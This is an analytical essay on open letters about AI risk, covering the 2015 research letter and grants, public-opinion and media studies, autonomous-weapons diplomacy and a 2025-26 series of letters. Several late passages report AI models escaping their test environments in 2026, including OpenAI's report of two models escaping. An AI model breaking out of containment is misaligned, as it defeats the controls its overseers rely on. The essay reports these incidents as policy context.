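The first well-known AI letter was about research. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, then less than a year old, brought AI researchers, economists and others to a private conference in Puerto Rico. A few days later it published an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, which recommended more research on making sure that increasingly capable AI systems do what people want. The signatories included Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, Stuart Russell and the founders of DeepMind. Like the economists eleven years later, they did not mention a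 sum or a funder.

Unlike the economists, they attached a research agenda, a paper by Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark that set out questions for the near and long term. Some were technical, such as how to prove that a system meets its specification, check that the specification is what people actually want, and keep control of a system that turns out to be wrong. Others were about law, ethics and autonomous weapons. The paper also called for better forecasts of AI's effect on jobs and research into policies that might soften it, which is close to what *We Must Act Now* called for.

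Within days of the letter's release, Musk announced he would give the institute $10 million for a worldwide research programme. The institute invited proposals and had outside experts review them. Nearly 300 teams applied. The Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, added about $1.2 million to fund more of the good applications.

In July 2015 the institute announced 37 winners, who were to share about $7 million. The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to Nick Bostrom for a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre on AI policy. The other 36 averaged about $150,000 each. Several teams worked on how AI systems could learn human preferences by observing people. Manuela Veloso at Carnegie Mellon University studied how AI systems could explain their decisions, and Michael Webb at Stanford looked at how to keep AI's economic effects beneficial.

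Some of the money went to people who had signed the letter. Russell helped write the research agenda and then received a grant of about $340,000. The organisation that published the letter also ran the grant competition. A critic like Karpf could object strongly to these connections, but very few people worked on these problems in 2015, so it would have been hard to find competent applicants with no connection to the letter. The open competition and outside reviewers were a reasonable, if imperfect, safeguard.

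The letter probably did not persuade Musk to give the money, since he had warned publicly about AI in 2014, attended the conference and sat on the institute's advisory board. But it could show that respected AI researchers considered the subject legitimate, which made it easier for a university scientist to apply for funding. A single donor could also pay for the programme without anyone's permission. That helps to explain why the signatories got what they asked for within months, whereas no lab has ever paused in response to a letter.

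### Letters that asked for public money

Later signatories were more open about money. The pause letter's secondary demands included public funding for safety research. In October 2023 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 22 others published *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, a short paper that works much like an open letter. They asked major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. The journal *Science* published a revised version the following May.

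A demand that companies spend a third of a budget on safety is hard to check. AI companies do not publish comparable figures for safety spending, and work such as making a model follow instructions could count as safety or as product development. OpenAI made a related promise in July 2023, to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling superintelligent AI. Ten months later it disbanded the team responsible, and outsiders had no way to measure how much of the promised computing power the team had received.

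Requests to a legislature can be far more precise. In April 2024 Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, led dozens of companies, universities and nonprofits in asking Congress to approve the $47.7 million increase in Biden's budget request for AI work at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST housed the new US AI Safety Institute. That October more than 60 organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, asked Congress to establish the institute permanently in law, which would have made its funding more secure.

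The April letter answers all five questions better than most calls to action. Congress had to act, a line in the spending bill would have met the demand, and the fiscal year began on October 1. Taxpayers would have paid and NIST would have received the money, though companies also stood to gain from a federal partner in testing. The demand was clear enough that its failure was easy to see. Congress never passed a regular budget for that year, and a stopgap law kept most agencies close to their previous funding.

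### Why asking for money invites suspicion

Suppose someone invites 100 economists to sign a statement that AI's effects on the economy are an urgent problem, and 30 of them believe it. If signing brings no benefit, all 30 might sign, along with five others who don't believe it but want to please a colleague. Then 30 of the 35 signers, or 86%, believe the statement.

Now suppose the statement also asks for large grants for economists, and this attracts 40 more of the unconvinced. The list grows to 75 names, but the chance that a given signatory is a believer falls to 30 in 75, or 40%. The believers are as sincere as before, but readers can no longer pick them out, which is the point of Karpf's comparison with political science. By contrast, the physicists who refused "Star Wars" money in the 1980s gave up funding they could have had, so their signatures were stronger evidence of what they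 believed.

A request for money can also distract from a warning. If signatories say that a danger is urgent and then ask for five years of research, a reader may wonder whether it is. DeLong made a related complaint about the phrase "must act now to understand", because he thought people should understand before acting.

Sometimes, though, the obstacle is a lack of money. In 1939, Leo Szilard's group could not test a chain reaction without buying graphite. The people best placed to notice a gap in knowledge are usually those who would be paid to fill it, so ignoring experts with a financial interest would mean ignoring most experts. It makes more sense to ask whether they could have proposed a cheaper remedy and whether outsiders could compete for the money.

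The source of the money matters as well. Economists who study AI's effect on jobs increasingly depend on AI companies for grants and data. Anthropic accepts proposals from universities, independent institutes and nonprofits, and OpenAI calls the research it supports independent, but both companies choose the projects. DLN News (2026) quoted DeVaan, who has studied donations by the very rich, as saying that "the fox can't guard the henhouse" and that governments should do their own research on AI's benefits and harms.

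That suggests a weakness in *We Must Act Now* that is nearly the opposite of the one Karpf complains about. If Brynjolfsson is right that a lack of good data is among the biggest obstacles, the statement could have asked Congress to fund a regular survey of how employers use AI, and specified a budget and a start date. This would have been a plain request for funding, and some signatories would have used the results, but it would have been more useful than the demand they published.

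### "Call to action" in US tax law

American charity lawyers use the phrase "call to action" in a narrower sense. Section 501(c)(3) charities may do only limited lobbying. Many can choose a formula that lets them spend up to 20% of their first $500,000 of charitable expenditure on lobbying, and lower percentages of the rest, up to $1 million a year. They may spend no more than a quarter of the permitted amount on grassroots lobbying, which means trying to influence legislation through the public.

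Under the Treasury's rules for charities that choose the formula, a message to the public generally counts as grassroots lobbying only if it refers to specific legislation, takes a position on it and contains a call to action. The rules recognise four kinds of call to action. The charity can tell readers to contact a legislator, give them a legislator's contact details, or provide a petition or something similar for them to send. It can also name legislators who will vote on the bill, for example by identifying them as opposed or undecided.

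The pause letter was obviously a call to action in the everyday sense, but it almost certainly wasn't one under these rules, because it told AI labs to stop and did not ask readers to contact Congress. *We Must Act Now* mentions no legislation. However, a charity that signs a letter asking Congress for $47.7 million for NIST is lobbying directly, because spending bills are legislation and a message sent straight to legislators can be lobbying without a call to action.

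The limits on lobbying apply to a charity's spending, not to what its staff sign as private citizens. They also allow a lot of lobbying, so they can't explain why most AI letters are vague. But they give a charity that organises letters a small reason not to name a bill, even when naming one would make the demand clearer.

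## Do letters change news coverage and public opinion?

A letter that makes no specific request can still have an effect if journalists cover it, readers start to care about the issue and politicians respond to those readers. Researchers have studied each of these steps, but hardly any studies tested an actual letter about AI. The evidence is strongest for the effect on readers, as experiments show that a few headlines about AI risk can change people's survey answers soon afterwards. No study appears to have traced a lasting change in public opinion to an AI letter.

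### Coverage of AI risk in 2023

On May 30, 2023, the day the extinction statement came out, CNN (2023) reported that top AI scientists and others had "again voiced deep concern for the future of humanity". CNN would not have published that article without the statement, but it might have run a different story about AI risk that day instead. A count of articles about a letter therefore doesn't show how much coverage the letter added.

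Researchers estimate the effect of an event on news coverage by comparing articles from before and after it. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) grouped the words in news articles by the situations they evoke, counting words such as "risk" and "harm" towards danger. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share of language about warnings roughly tripled, and the share describing risky situations nearly doubled. Journalists also referred more often to "AI risks" without explaining what they were. But the study divides the articles at ChatGPT's release, so it can't separate the effect of a letter from that of everything else that followed.

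Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, used the same dividing line for opinion pieces in Swedish newspapers. They found 318 pieces published between January 2000 and October 2023 that mentioned AI, of which 74 were really about it. Three academics, from economics, computer science and political science, divided up the 74 and recorded whether each piece's main argument concerned a short-term risk, such as police using unreliable facial recognition, or a long-term one, such as a threat to humanity.

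The number of pieces grew quickly from January 2023, mostly because more people wrote about short-term risks. Over the whole period, 31 pieces were about short-term risk and 11 about long-term risk, while the other 32 did not argue about risk. Academics wrote eight of the 11 pieces on long-term risk, and people from industry wrote or co-wrote the other three. One mathematician wrote four of the 11. No politician or campaign group wrote about long-term risk, and neither did any of the computer scientists, who were the largest group of academics.

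The Swedish debate had also started more than a month before the pause letter. On February 18, 2023, *Göteborgs-Posten* published a piece accusing leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette. Six days later it ran another arguing that scares about AI were hiding the real problems. (Moa Johansson, one of the study's authors, co-wrote the second piece, so a colleague classified it.) The pause letter may have encouraged more people to write, but the study included too few pieces on long-term risk to detect a modest increase.

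In the United States, *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation* (Mitts and Raviv, 2024) combined an analysis of news coverage with an experiment on a representative sample of Americans. The experiment randomly varied both the message people saw and its source, then measured their support for regulating AI. This design suits the study of open letters because organisers hope the signatories' names will add to the effect of the message. The experiment covered three themes prominent in the past year's news: racial bias in automated decisions, job losses from automation, and the social effects of language models. Extinction was not among them, which suggests that it had not pushed other concerns out of the news, even in the year of the two letters.

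### Why GPT-4 spoils the comparison

Even with a perfect count of stories, researchers would struggle to isolate the effect of the pause letter, because OpenAI had released GPT-4 about two weeks before news outlets reported on the letter. The invented numbers below show how many stories about AI risk a newspaper publishes each week. GPT-4 comes out at the start of week 5 and the letter at the start of week 7.

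| Week | Stories published | Without the letter, if interest in GPT-4 had kept growing | Without the letter, if interest in GPT-4 had vanished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 10 each week | | |
| 5 | 20 | | |
| 6 | 24 | | |
| 7 | 40 | 28 | 10 |
| 8 | 36 | 32 | 10 |
| 9 | 32 | 36 | 10 |
| 10 | 28 | 40 | 10 |
| Average, weeks 7 to 10 | 34 | 34 | 10 |

A simple before-and-after estimate of the letter's effect is 20 extra stories a week, the difference between the average of 14 in weeks 1 to 6 and the average of 34 in weeks 7 to 10.

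That estimate assumes the paper would otherwise have gone back to 14 stories a week. But coverage was already rising when the letter appeared. If it had kept rising by four stories a week without the letter, the paper would have averaged 34 stories a week anyway, and the letter would only have made some stories appear earlier, without adding to the total. If interest in GPT-4 had instead vanished at once, the letter would have added 24 stories a week. The same ten numbers fit both accounts, and two weeks of coverage between the events are too few to show which is right.

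Researchers could separate the letter's effect from GPT-4's with a comparison group, such as a country where GPT-4 made the news but the letter did not. Both were international stories, so a good comparison would be hard to find. The extinction statement's effect is slightly easier to isolate because no comparable release came two weeks before it. But Geoffrey Hinton had left Google at the start of that month, and AI was already in the news almost constantly.

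### Polls about the two letters

In April 2023 the think tank Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 American adults about a pause on some kinds of AI research, and weighted the answers to match the US population. It estimated that 51% supported a pause and 25% opposed one. Supporters outnumbered opponents in every demographic group it examined, though men were about one and a half times as likely as women to oppose a pause.

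The polling company YouGov had recently found 58% to 61% in favour, depending on the wording. In one version of the question, YouGov told respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter. Rethink Priorities said only that "some" had, and added that other technology leaders disagreed. The signature count may explain part of the gap between the two polls, but they also used different samples. One of YouGov's versions also included an opposing view, and support was still 60%.

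These polls show that many people liked the idea of a pause once they heard it described, but they can't show that the letter persuaded anyone. To show that, pollsters would have had to ask the same question before the letter came out, when hardly anyone was discussing a six-month pause.

Polls on regulation go back further. In November 2022, before either letter, a Harris-MITRE poll found that 82% of Americans would support government regulation of AI. In January 2023 Monmouth University asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and 55% were in favour. Rethink Priorities asked nearly the same question in April, and 70% said yes. The first letter came out between those two polls, but so did GPT-4, and a change of pollster alone can move a result by several points.

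Despite public support for a pause, 72% of respondents in the April poll worried little or not at all about AI's negative effects in their daily lives, and more expected AI to do good than harm. Only 4% picked AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, while 42% picked nuclear war.

Elsey and Moss of Rethink Priorities polled 2,503 Americans about the extinction statement on June 2 and 3, days after it came out. *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* (Rethink Priorities, 2023) later reported that most people saw reducing AI risk as a global priority. Without a poll from before the statement, nobody can tell how many of them already held that view.

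Some of the pollsters also have a stake in the results. AI Impacts noted that the AI Policy Institute, whose poll found 49% support for a legally enforced pause, advocates caution about AI. AI Impacts also warned that Rethink Priorities and others might have agendas.

### What people say after seeing a warning

Experiments can give better evidence of cause and effect, because the researchers decide who sees a warning. In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that works to raise public awareness of threats to humanity, showed 350 Americans one article or video each, with 50 people for each of the seven items. It asked them before and after to name three events that could cause human extinction within a century and to rate their concern about AI from 0 to 10.

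Three of the items came from coverage of the pause letter. Two were interviews in which Stuart Russell (on CNN) and Gary Marcus (on CNBC) explained why AI needed a pause, and the third was a Fox News video of the White House responding to the letter. Awareness of AI as an extinction risk rose in 48% of those who watched either interview and in about 30% of Fox video viewers. Average concern rose by 1.5 points after the CNN interview, 1.3 after the CNBC interview and 0.7 after the Fox video.

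The Observatory suggested that trusted outlets have more influence, since over 80% of the participants who saw the CNN and CNBC items trusted the outlet to some degree, compared with roughly 60% for Fox. But with 50 people per group, the gap between 48% and 30% could be chance. The design also inflates every result. Many people who are asked what might end humanity, shown a video about AI and then asked again will mention AI because they can guess what the survey is about. A control group that watched an unrelated video would have shown how much of the change came from answering the question twice.

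Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans and some Britons. One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to human existence. Other groups read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All the headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in writing would not affect the answers.

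The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. A rise of 0.25 is equivalent to one person in four raising their rating by a point and the rest not changing theirs. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the rise was 0.31, but this is weak evidence because Hoes and Gilardi tested many effects.

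The experiments showed no consistent fall in concern about present harms, though *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that institutions might still divert attention or money from those harms. Participants did not read a list of signatories, so the results apply to the news coverage a letter might produce, not to the letter itself.

Longer exposure to the issue may change opinions more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compared 89 people's answers before and after the Harvard event, a talk and discussion. Their median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%. Among people who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it. Among self-described experts, none raised it and 20% lowered it. Again there was no control group, but the pattern is plausible. If it holds, news of a letter would most influence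 people who had never thought about the issue, who are also unlikely to read past the headline.

All of these studies measured opinions immediately after one exposure, so they can't show whether people more often forget a headline within days or become more worried as they see similar ones for months.

### The Oregon Petition

The closest experimental test of the effect of a long list of signatures concerns climate change. According to its website, over 31,000 American scientists have signed the Oregon Petition, which states that no scientific evidence shows human emissions will cause catastrophic warming. The names include Charles Darwin and members of the Spice Girls, and fewer than 1% of the signatories have a background in climate or atmospheric science.

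*Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2017) used the petition as an example of misinformation that people actually encounter. The researchers first showed six common arguments against climate science to a representative sample of 1,000 Americans. Participants were most familiar with and most convinced by the argument that scientists disagree about whether humans are causing climate change, which is the impression the petition creates.

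The team then asked 2,167 people, recruited online, what percentage of scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. Participants were randomly assigned to groups that saw different material, and then answered again. Some saw a copy of the petition without its source. Others saw a pie chart stating that 97% of climate scientists agree, and others saw the chart followed by the petition. Two more groups read a warning between the chart and the petition. The general warning said that politically motivated groups try to make scientists seem divided, and the detailed one added the facts about the petition's signatories.

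| What participants saw | Estimated agreement before | Estimated agreement after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A word puzzle | 72.2% | 72.5% | +0.4 |
| The 97% chart | 70.6% | 90.3% | +19.7 |
| The petition | 72.0% | 63.1% | −9.0 |
| The chart, then the petition | 73.5% | 73.0% | −0.5 |
| The chart, a general warning, then the petition | 73.3% | 79.8% | +6.5 |
| The chart, both warnings, then the petition | 71.2% | 83.9% | +12.7 |

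The petition lowered people's estimates by nine points, even though its list of names provides almost no evidence of what climate scientists think. The petition also cancelled the effect of the accurate chart. Knowing who had signed helped a lot, since the group that read both warnings kept about two thirds of the chart's effect.

Participants read the 31,000 figure and the claim about the evidence together, so the experiment can't show how much the number itself mattered. The effect was mostly limited to what participants thought scientists believed. Participants' own views on whether climate change was happening, and how much they worried about it, barely changed. Van der Linden and some of his colleagues have argued elsewhere that a change in perceived consensus gradually shifts other beliefs, but in this experiment only the 97% chart had any such effect, a small rise in support for public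 action.

Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017), in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, also showed the petition's text to 392 people. Strong supporters of free markets became less likely to accept that humans are warming the planet, while people with little sympathy for free markets became more likely to. The second group may have recognized that the petition was misleading and reacted against it. A letter about AI could similarly harden opinions on both sides if readers associate the signatories with a political camp.

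Cook and colleagues also found that a news article giving equal space to mainstream climate scientists and dissenters lowered perceived agreement among scientists to 64%, from 69% in the control group. If reporters present two lists of signatories as equals, a counter-letter could therefore weaken an earlier letter without matching its number of signatures or persuading anyone that it was wrong. *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change* lists further experiments in which similarly simple material lowered perceived agreement.

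Genuine signatures can mislead people too. AI researchers are divided about the risk of extinction from AI, but someone who sees only the extinction statement, or only the BCS letter, might conclude that nearly the whole field agrees with it.

### Do extinction warnings move people to act?

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argued that campaigners should stop using the risk of extinction to mobilise the public. Two of the authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI. They agreed that the risk was serious and called the extinction statement probably the most successful attempt so far to attract attention to it, but they saw little sign that the attention had led to pressure for regulation.

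They gave three psychological reasons. First, people avoid thinking about their own death and cling to their existing worldview when reminded of it. Second, people underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast of very rapid progress feels unrealistic. Third, people engage more with problems they can connect to their own lives, and nobody has experienced an AI takeover.

In October 2025 the team tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Participants repeatedly saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. Jobs ranked first overall, children also did well, and existential risk ranked last. Existential risk ranked last or second-to-last in most demographic groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

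This kind of test forces people to choose, so it ranks messages well but can't show whether any of them leads to action. Suppose messages about jobs, children and extinction persuade 30, 28 and 25 people in 100, respectively, to write to their representative. Extinction ranks last, as it would if the numbers were 3, 2 and 0, but it works nearly as well as the others. The team's focus groups also give a reason to doubt the winning theme, because people who cared a lot about jobs rarely connected that worry to politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

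The results depend on which messages were tested, too. One line about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health, which would otherwise have been neutral. The existential risk theme also had only three messages, but it did poorly enough across the population that better wording probably would not have moved it to first place.

The team's data on internet searches bear more directly on letters. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when news outlets reported on suicides that followed conversations with chatbots. Charts of search trends usually show interest relative to the highest point, so a later spike can make earlier rises look tiny, and people who heard about a letter may have searched for something else. Still, a letter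 that changed what millions of people cared about should probably have produced some visible rise in searches.

In June 2025, surveys of about 2,000 people in each of five countries found that the public considered AI less important than war, climate change or unemployment. This supports the claim that extinction warnings had not produced a mass movement. It is weaker evidence that letters in general are ineffective, because some organisers aim to reach officials or colleagues, who can act without a mass movement.

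### Does Congress follow the public?

Even if a letter changed public opinion, politicians would still have to respond to that change for it to affect policy. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, tested whether they do, using Twitter messages from 2017 to 2019. These included 4.9 million from the public with the hashtag #AI and 1,477 about AI from members of Congress. The data also included 5,773 *New York Times* articles.

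Schiff used keywords to sort messages by whether they framed AI in terms of innovation and the economy, ethics and social harm, or competition with countries such as China. A message could fit more than one frame. Schiff then tested whether Congress posted more about AI in weeks when the public did.

In a week when public attention was one standard deviation higher, a fairly large but not unusual increase, members of Congress posted about 1.5 more messages on AI than their usual 6.7, a rise of 22%. Messages about innovation rose 20%. Messages about ethics rose 13%, but that could easily have been chance because Congress posted only about two a week. Congress had almost no effect on the public in return.

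Schiff found no clear evidence that the public moves Congress on AI ethics, though the data can't rule out a modest effect. Over those three years, the share of Congress members' messages about AI that discussed ethics rose from almost none to about half, while the public's share rose only from 5% or 6% to 8%. Something other than the public must have driven most of the growth in Congress, perhaps experts, lobbying or events.

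Schiff warns that the results don't prove cause and effect, since a news event could have prompted both the public and Congress to post. People who used #AI on Twitter before ChatGPT were also unrepresentative of the public, and posting about an issue takes much less effort than passing a law. But the finding fits what happened in 2023, when the European lawmakers who cited the pause letter responded less than three weeks after news outlets first reported it. That left little time for public opinion to change and then influence them, so the letter had probably reached them directly or through the news.

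### Public opinion in late 2026

More Americans now mention AI when asked what could cause human extinction. Since December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory has repeatedly asked samples of about 300 people what the three most likely causes are. Its latest results appear in *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* ("xrisk" means existential risk).

| Survey | Named AI | Some events since the previous survey |
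|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | |
| April 2023 | 12% | ChatGPT's spread, GPT-4, the pause letter |
| April 2024 | 15% | The extinction statement, the Bletchley summit |
| December 2025 | 24% | The calls for red lines and for a ban on superintelligence |
| Late 2026 | 34% | The economists' and employees' letters, AI systems escaping test environments |

The extinction statement came out during the period with the smallest rise, from 12% to 15%. With samples this small, that change could be chance, so the most widely quoted letter in the field had no clear effect on this measure eleven months later. An earlier effect may have faded by then.

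The ten-point increase in 2026 is probably real, since chance would not normally produce one that large. The Existential Risk Observatory suggests that faster AI progress and a summer of news about rogue AI caused it. Several letters came out in the same months, but the surveys can't separate their effect from that of the incidents. The Observatory also cautions that its method is rough, that some participants don't take the questions seriously, and that the 34% means little by itself. The trend is more informative because the question stayed the same.

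Americans of both parties also say they want strict rules. Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (2026) reports that in a survey of 1,007 likely voters, 84% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans agreed that companies should not build AI until they can control it. Only 72% of each party wanted mandatory safety tests before release. That is odd, because testing is a much milder demand than not building at all, and it would be hard to know whether a system is controllable without testing it. Many respondents were probably reacting to how reassuring each phrase sounded, so it is risky to cite such numbers as support for a particular letter's demand.

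## Can a series of letters keep AI risk in public conversation?

The effect of one letter may fade within days, but organisers can publish another. Researchers and company heads signed three texts about autonomous weapons between 2015 and 2018, and the UN talks they hoped to influence reached a decision in November 2026. A second series, about advanced AI in general, began in September 2025 and included five texts in just under thirteen months.

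### Three texts about autonomous weapons

In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute released a letter at an AI conference in Buenos Aires asking for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. The ban would cover weapons that pick and attack targets without human intervention, such as a small armed drone that searches a city for people who match a description, but not cruise missiles or remotely piloted drones. The signatories' main argument was that armies could mass-produce autonomous weapons from ordinary parts, whereas nuclear bombs need materials that are expensive and hard to get. If major powers began an arms race, terrorists and dictators would soon get autonomous weapons too. Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis signed, and the letter made news around the world.

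The issue was already on the UN's agenda. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, had started work in 2013, and members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) had first met on the subject in May 2014. The letter gave diplomats evidence that many of the people who might build such weapons did not want to.

The new signatories in August 2017 were heads of AI and robotics companies. They had timed their letter for the opening day of a new CCW expert group, but the UN had cancelled that meeting because some states had not paid their contributions. The signatories regretted the cancellation, offered technical advice and implored governments to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers". Their letter does not contain the word "ban", although some newspapers reported that they had demanded one.

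Unlike earlier letters, the 2018 pledge committed the signatories themselves. Google DeepMind signed as an organisation. In February 2025 its owner, Google, dropped its own broader promise not to develop AI for weapons. This suggests that promises made in 2018 had lost some of their force, although it did not break the pledge, which covers only lethal autonomous weapons.

No equally prominent AI letter about these weapons followed, but the issue stayed on the UN's agenda for eight more years. The CCW's members kept scheduling meetings, Stop Killer Robots kept lobbying them, and several governments wanted a treaty.

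### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The CCW's seventh review conference ended in Geneva on November 21, 2026. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed negotiating a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's own count of supporters halfway through the week, which included states that were only open to negotiating. But the CCW's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

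*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the draft's commitments weakened. Løvold writes as an advocate, working for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. By Thursday evening, "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday, delegates were discussing a "framework protocol", a term hardly anyone seemed to understand. At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still committed them to negotiate an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate", "prohibitions" and "restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the other two words were gone.

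*UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (Nzuzi Esengo, 2026) reports that an expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument on autonomous weapons, and that governments will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called this a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained that states had settled for talking about the issue "for the 14th year". ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that António Guterres had hoped for a binding deal in 2026, and that activists say drones able to strike targets independently have already been used in some conflicts.

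Eleven years after the first letter, governments have not met its demand, and a lack of attention does not explain why. Every delegate in Geneva knew about the issue, and most governments that took a position agreed with the letter. Russia argued that existing law was enough, and the United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia's head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. Another letter from AI researchers would have had to persuade the Russian and American governments, whose military planners do not want to be constrained.

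### Five texts about advanced AI

Autonomous weapons came up again in the second series. Its first text, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on robustly enforced limits that no AI developer or user may cross. The organisers gave a ban on weapons that kill without meaningful human control as an example, but did not ask signatories to endorse any particular limit. Another example was keeping AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons, as the United States and China had already agreed to do in principle.

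The call launched on September 22, 2025, with more than 200 individual signatories. Many had signed earlier AI letters, but this time former heads of state, Chinese academics, research institutes and the Chinese AI company Z.ai signed too. So did Brando Benifei, one of the lawmakers who had responded to the pause letter in 2023. Jackson (2025), in *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It’s Too Late*, pointed out that Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had each signed one of the 2023 texts but not this one, which asked for binding rules.

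The organisers considered their demand feasible because red lines are "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree". The weapons talks suggest that states can sometimes agree on very little. Governments will almost certainly miss the deadline. In late November 2026 Guterres called for a global framework on AI risks within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026), so even his timetable runs well into 2027.

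The closest thing to a response came on September 22, 2026, exactly a year after the launch. Leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, asked for mandatory testing of frontier models before release. They also asked UN members to consider an international body that would set standards, check compliance and convene governments when AI crosses agreed thresholds. The Next Web's *Dutch government publishes call from 21 countries and the EU* (2026) notes that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. The same day, Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, as Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports.

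The *Statement on Superintelligence* came a month after the call for red lines. Its new signatories were mostly from outside science and technology: Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck from the American right, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, evangelical leaders, the Vatican's AI adviser, and Prince Harry and Meghan. The Center for AI Safety called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety and noted that a wide range of news outlets had covered the statement.

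Supporters of the statement described its demand in different ways. The institute's press release called it a "prohibition", but in the same release Stuart Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objected that the statement didn't explain how a moratorium would work. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that agreeing on a goal can motivate people to work out the details. A year later, no government has adopted the prohibition.

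The dates on the institute's website can mislead anyone reconstructing the series. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), a press release dated March 27, 2026, says that the institute launched the initiative "today". But *AI experts, politicians urge end to superintelligence quest* (The Jakarta Post, 2025), an agency report published on October 22, 2025, says the launch happened that day. The institute's archive of letters has a third date, September 22, 2025. A reader who relied on the press release could count one letter twice.

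The Future of Life Institute also launched *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* on March 4, 2026. Individuals endorsed it, as did organisations including the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the technology institute of the AFL-CIO trade union federation, the conservative Institute for Family Studies, Progressive Democrats of America and several parents' groups. The Future of Life Institute presented the choice as one between AI that replaces people and AI that strengthens them, which shifted the emphasis from extinction to jobs, children and human dignity. The Seismic Foundation, which had found that messages about jobs and children appealed to Americans more than messages about extinction, also endorsed the declaration. It is hard to tell whether such a general demand has been met.

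The fourth demand in the series came closest to being met. In September 2026 more than 100 experts asked every frontier AI company to let independent evaluators work inside it, with access to its models, training and records of harm. The AI Evaluator Forum, which organised the letter, is a coalition of groups that do this kind of testing, so its members would get some of the work. David Duvenaud, who once led a team on alignment evaluations at Anthropic, signed because companies should not be "grading their own homework". But Vennavally-Rao reports that several companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had already promised to admit outside evaluators. The letter can't have caused those promises, though it may have put pressure on the other companies and affected the terms of access.

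Computer security researchers signed the October 2026 letter on containment alongside the AI scientists who usually sign such letters. David Lie, a professor at the University of Toronto, said the drafters had consulted people in both fields because AI models were breaking out of their test environments (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). The signatories wanted developers to keep advanced models off external networks at first. They also called for an international body to enforce safety standards, but governments have not created one. Yann LeCun did not sign and has attributed the breakouts mainly to bad engineering, according to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*.

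### Do letters fill the quiet months?

Dave Karpf has suggested that when a couple of months pass without public talk of transformative AI, someone manufactures it with a manifesto or letter. If so, letters should tend to appear when little else is happening, but the main ones have mostly appeared when a lot else was happening.

| Launched or first reported | Text | Nearby events |
|---|---|---|
| March 29, 2023 | Pause letter | GPT-4, two weeks earlier |
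| May 30, 2023 | Extinction statement | Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, four weeks earlier |
| September 22, 2025 | Red Lines call | UN General Assembly, same week; reports of suicides after chatbot conversations, from late August |
| October 22, 2025 | *Statement on Superintelligence* | Red Lines call, a month earlier |
| March 4, 2026 | Pro-Human Declaration | Dispute over limits on military AI, early 2026 |
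| July 28, 2026 | *Pacing the Frontier* | OpenAI's report of an escape by two models, shortly before |
| September 18, 2026 | Letter on independent evaluators | Further escapes over the summer; UN General Assembly, the following week |
| October 13, 2026 | Letter on containment | The same escapes |

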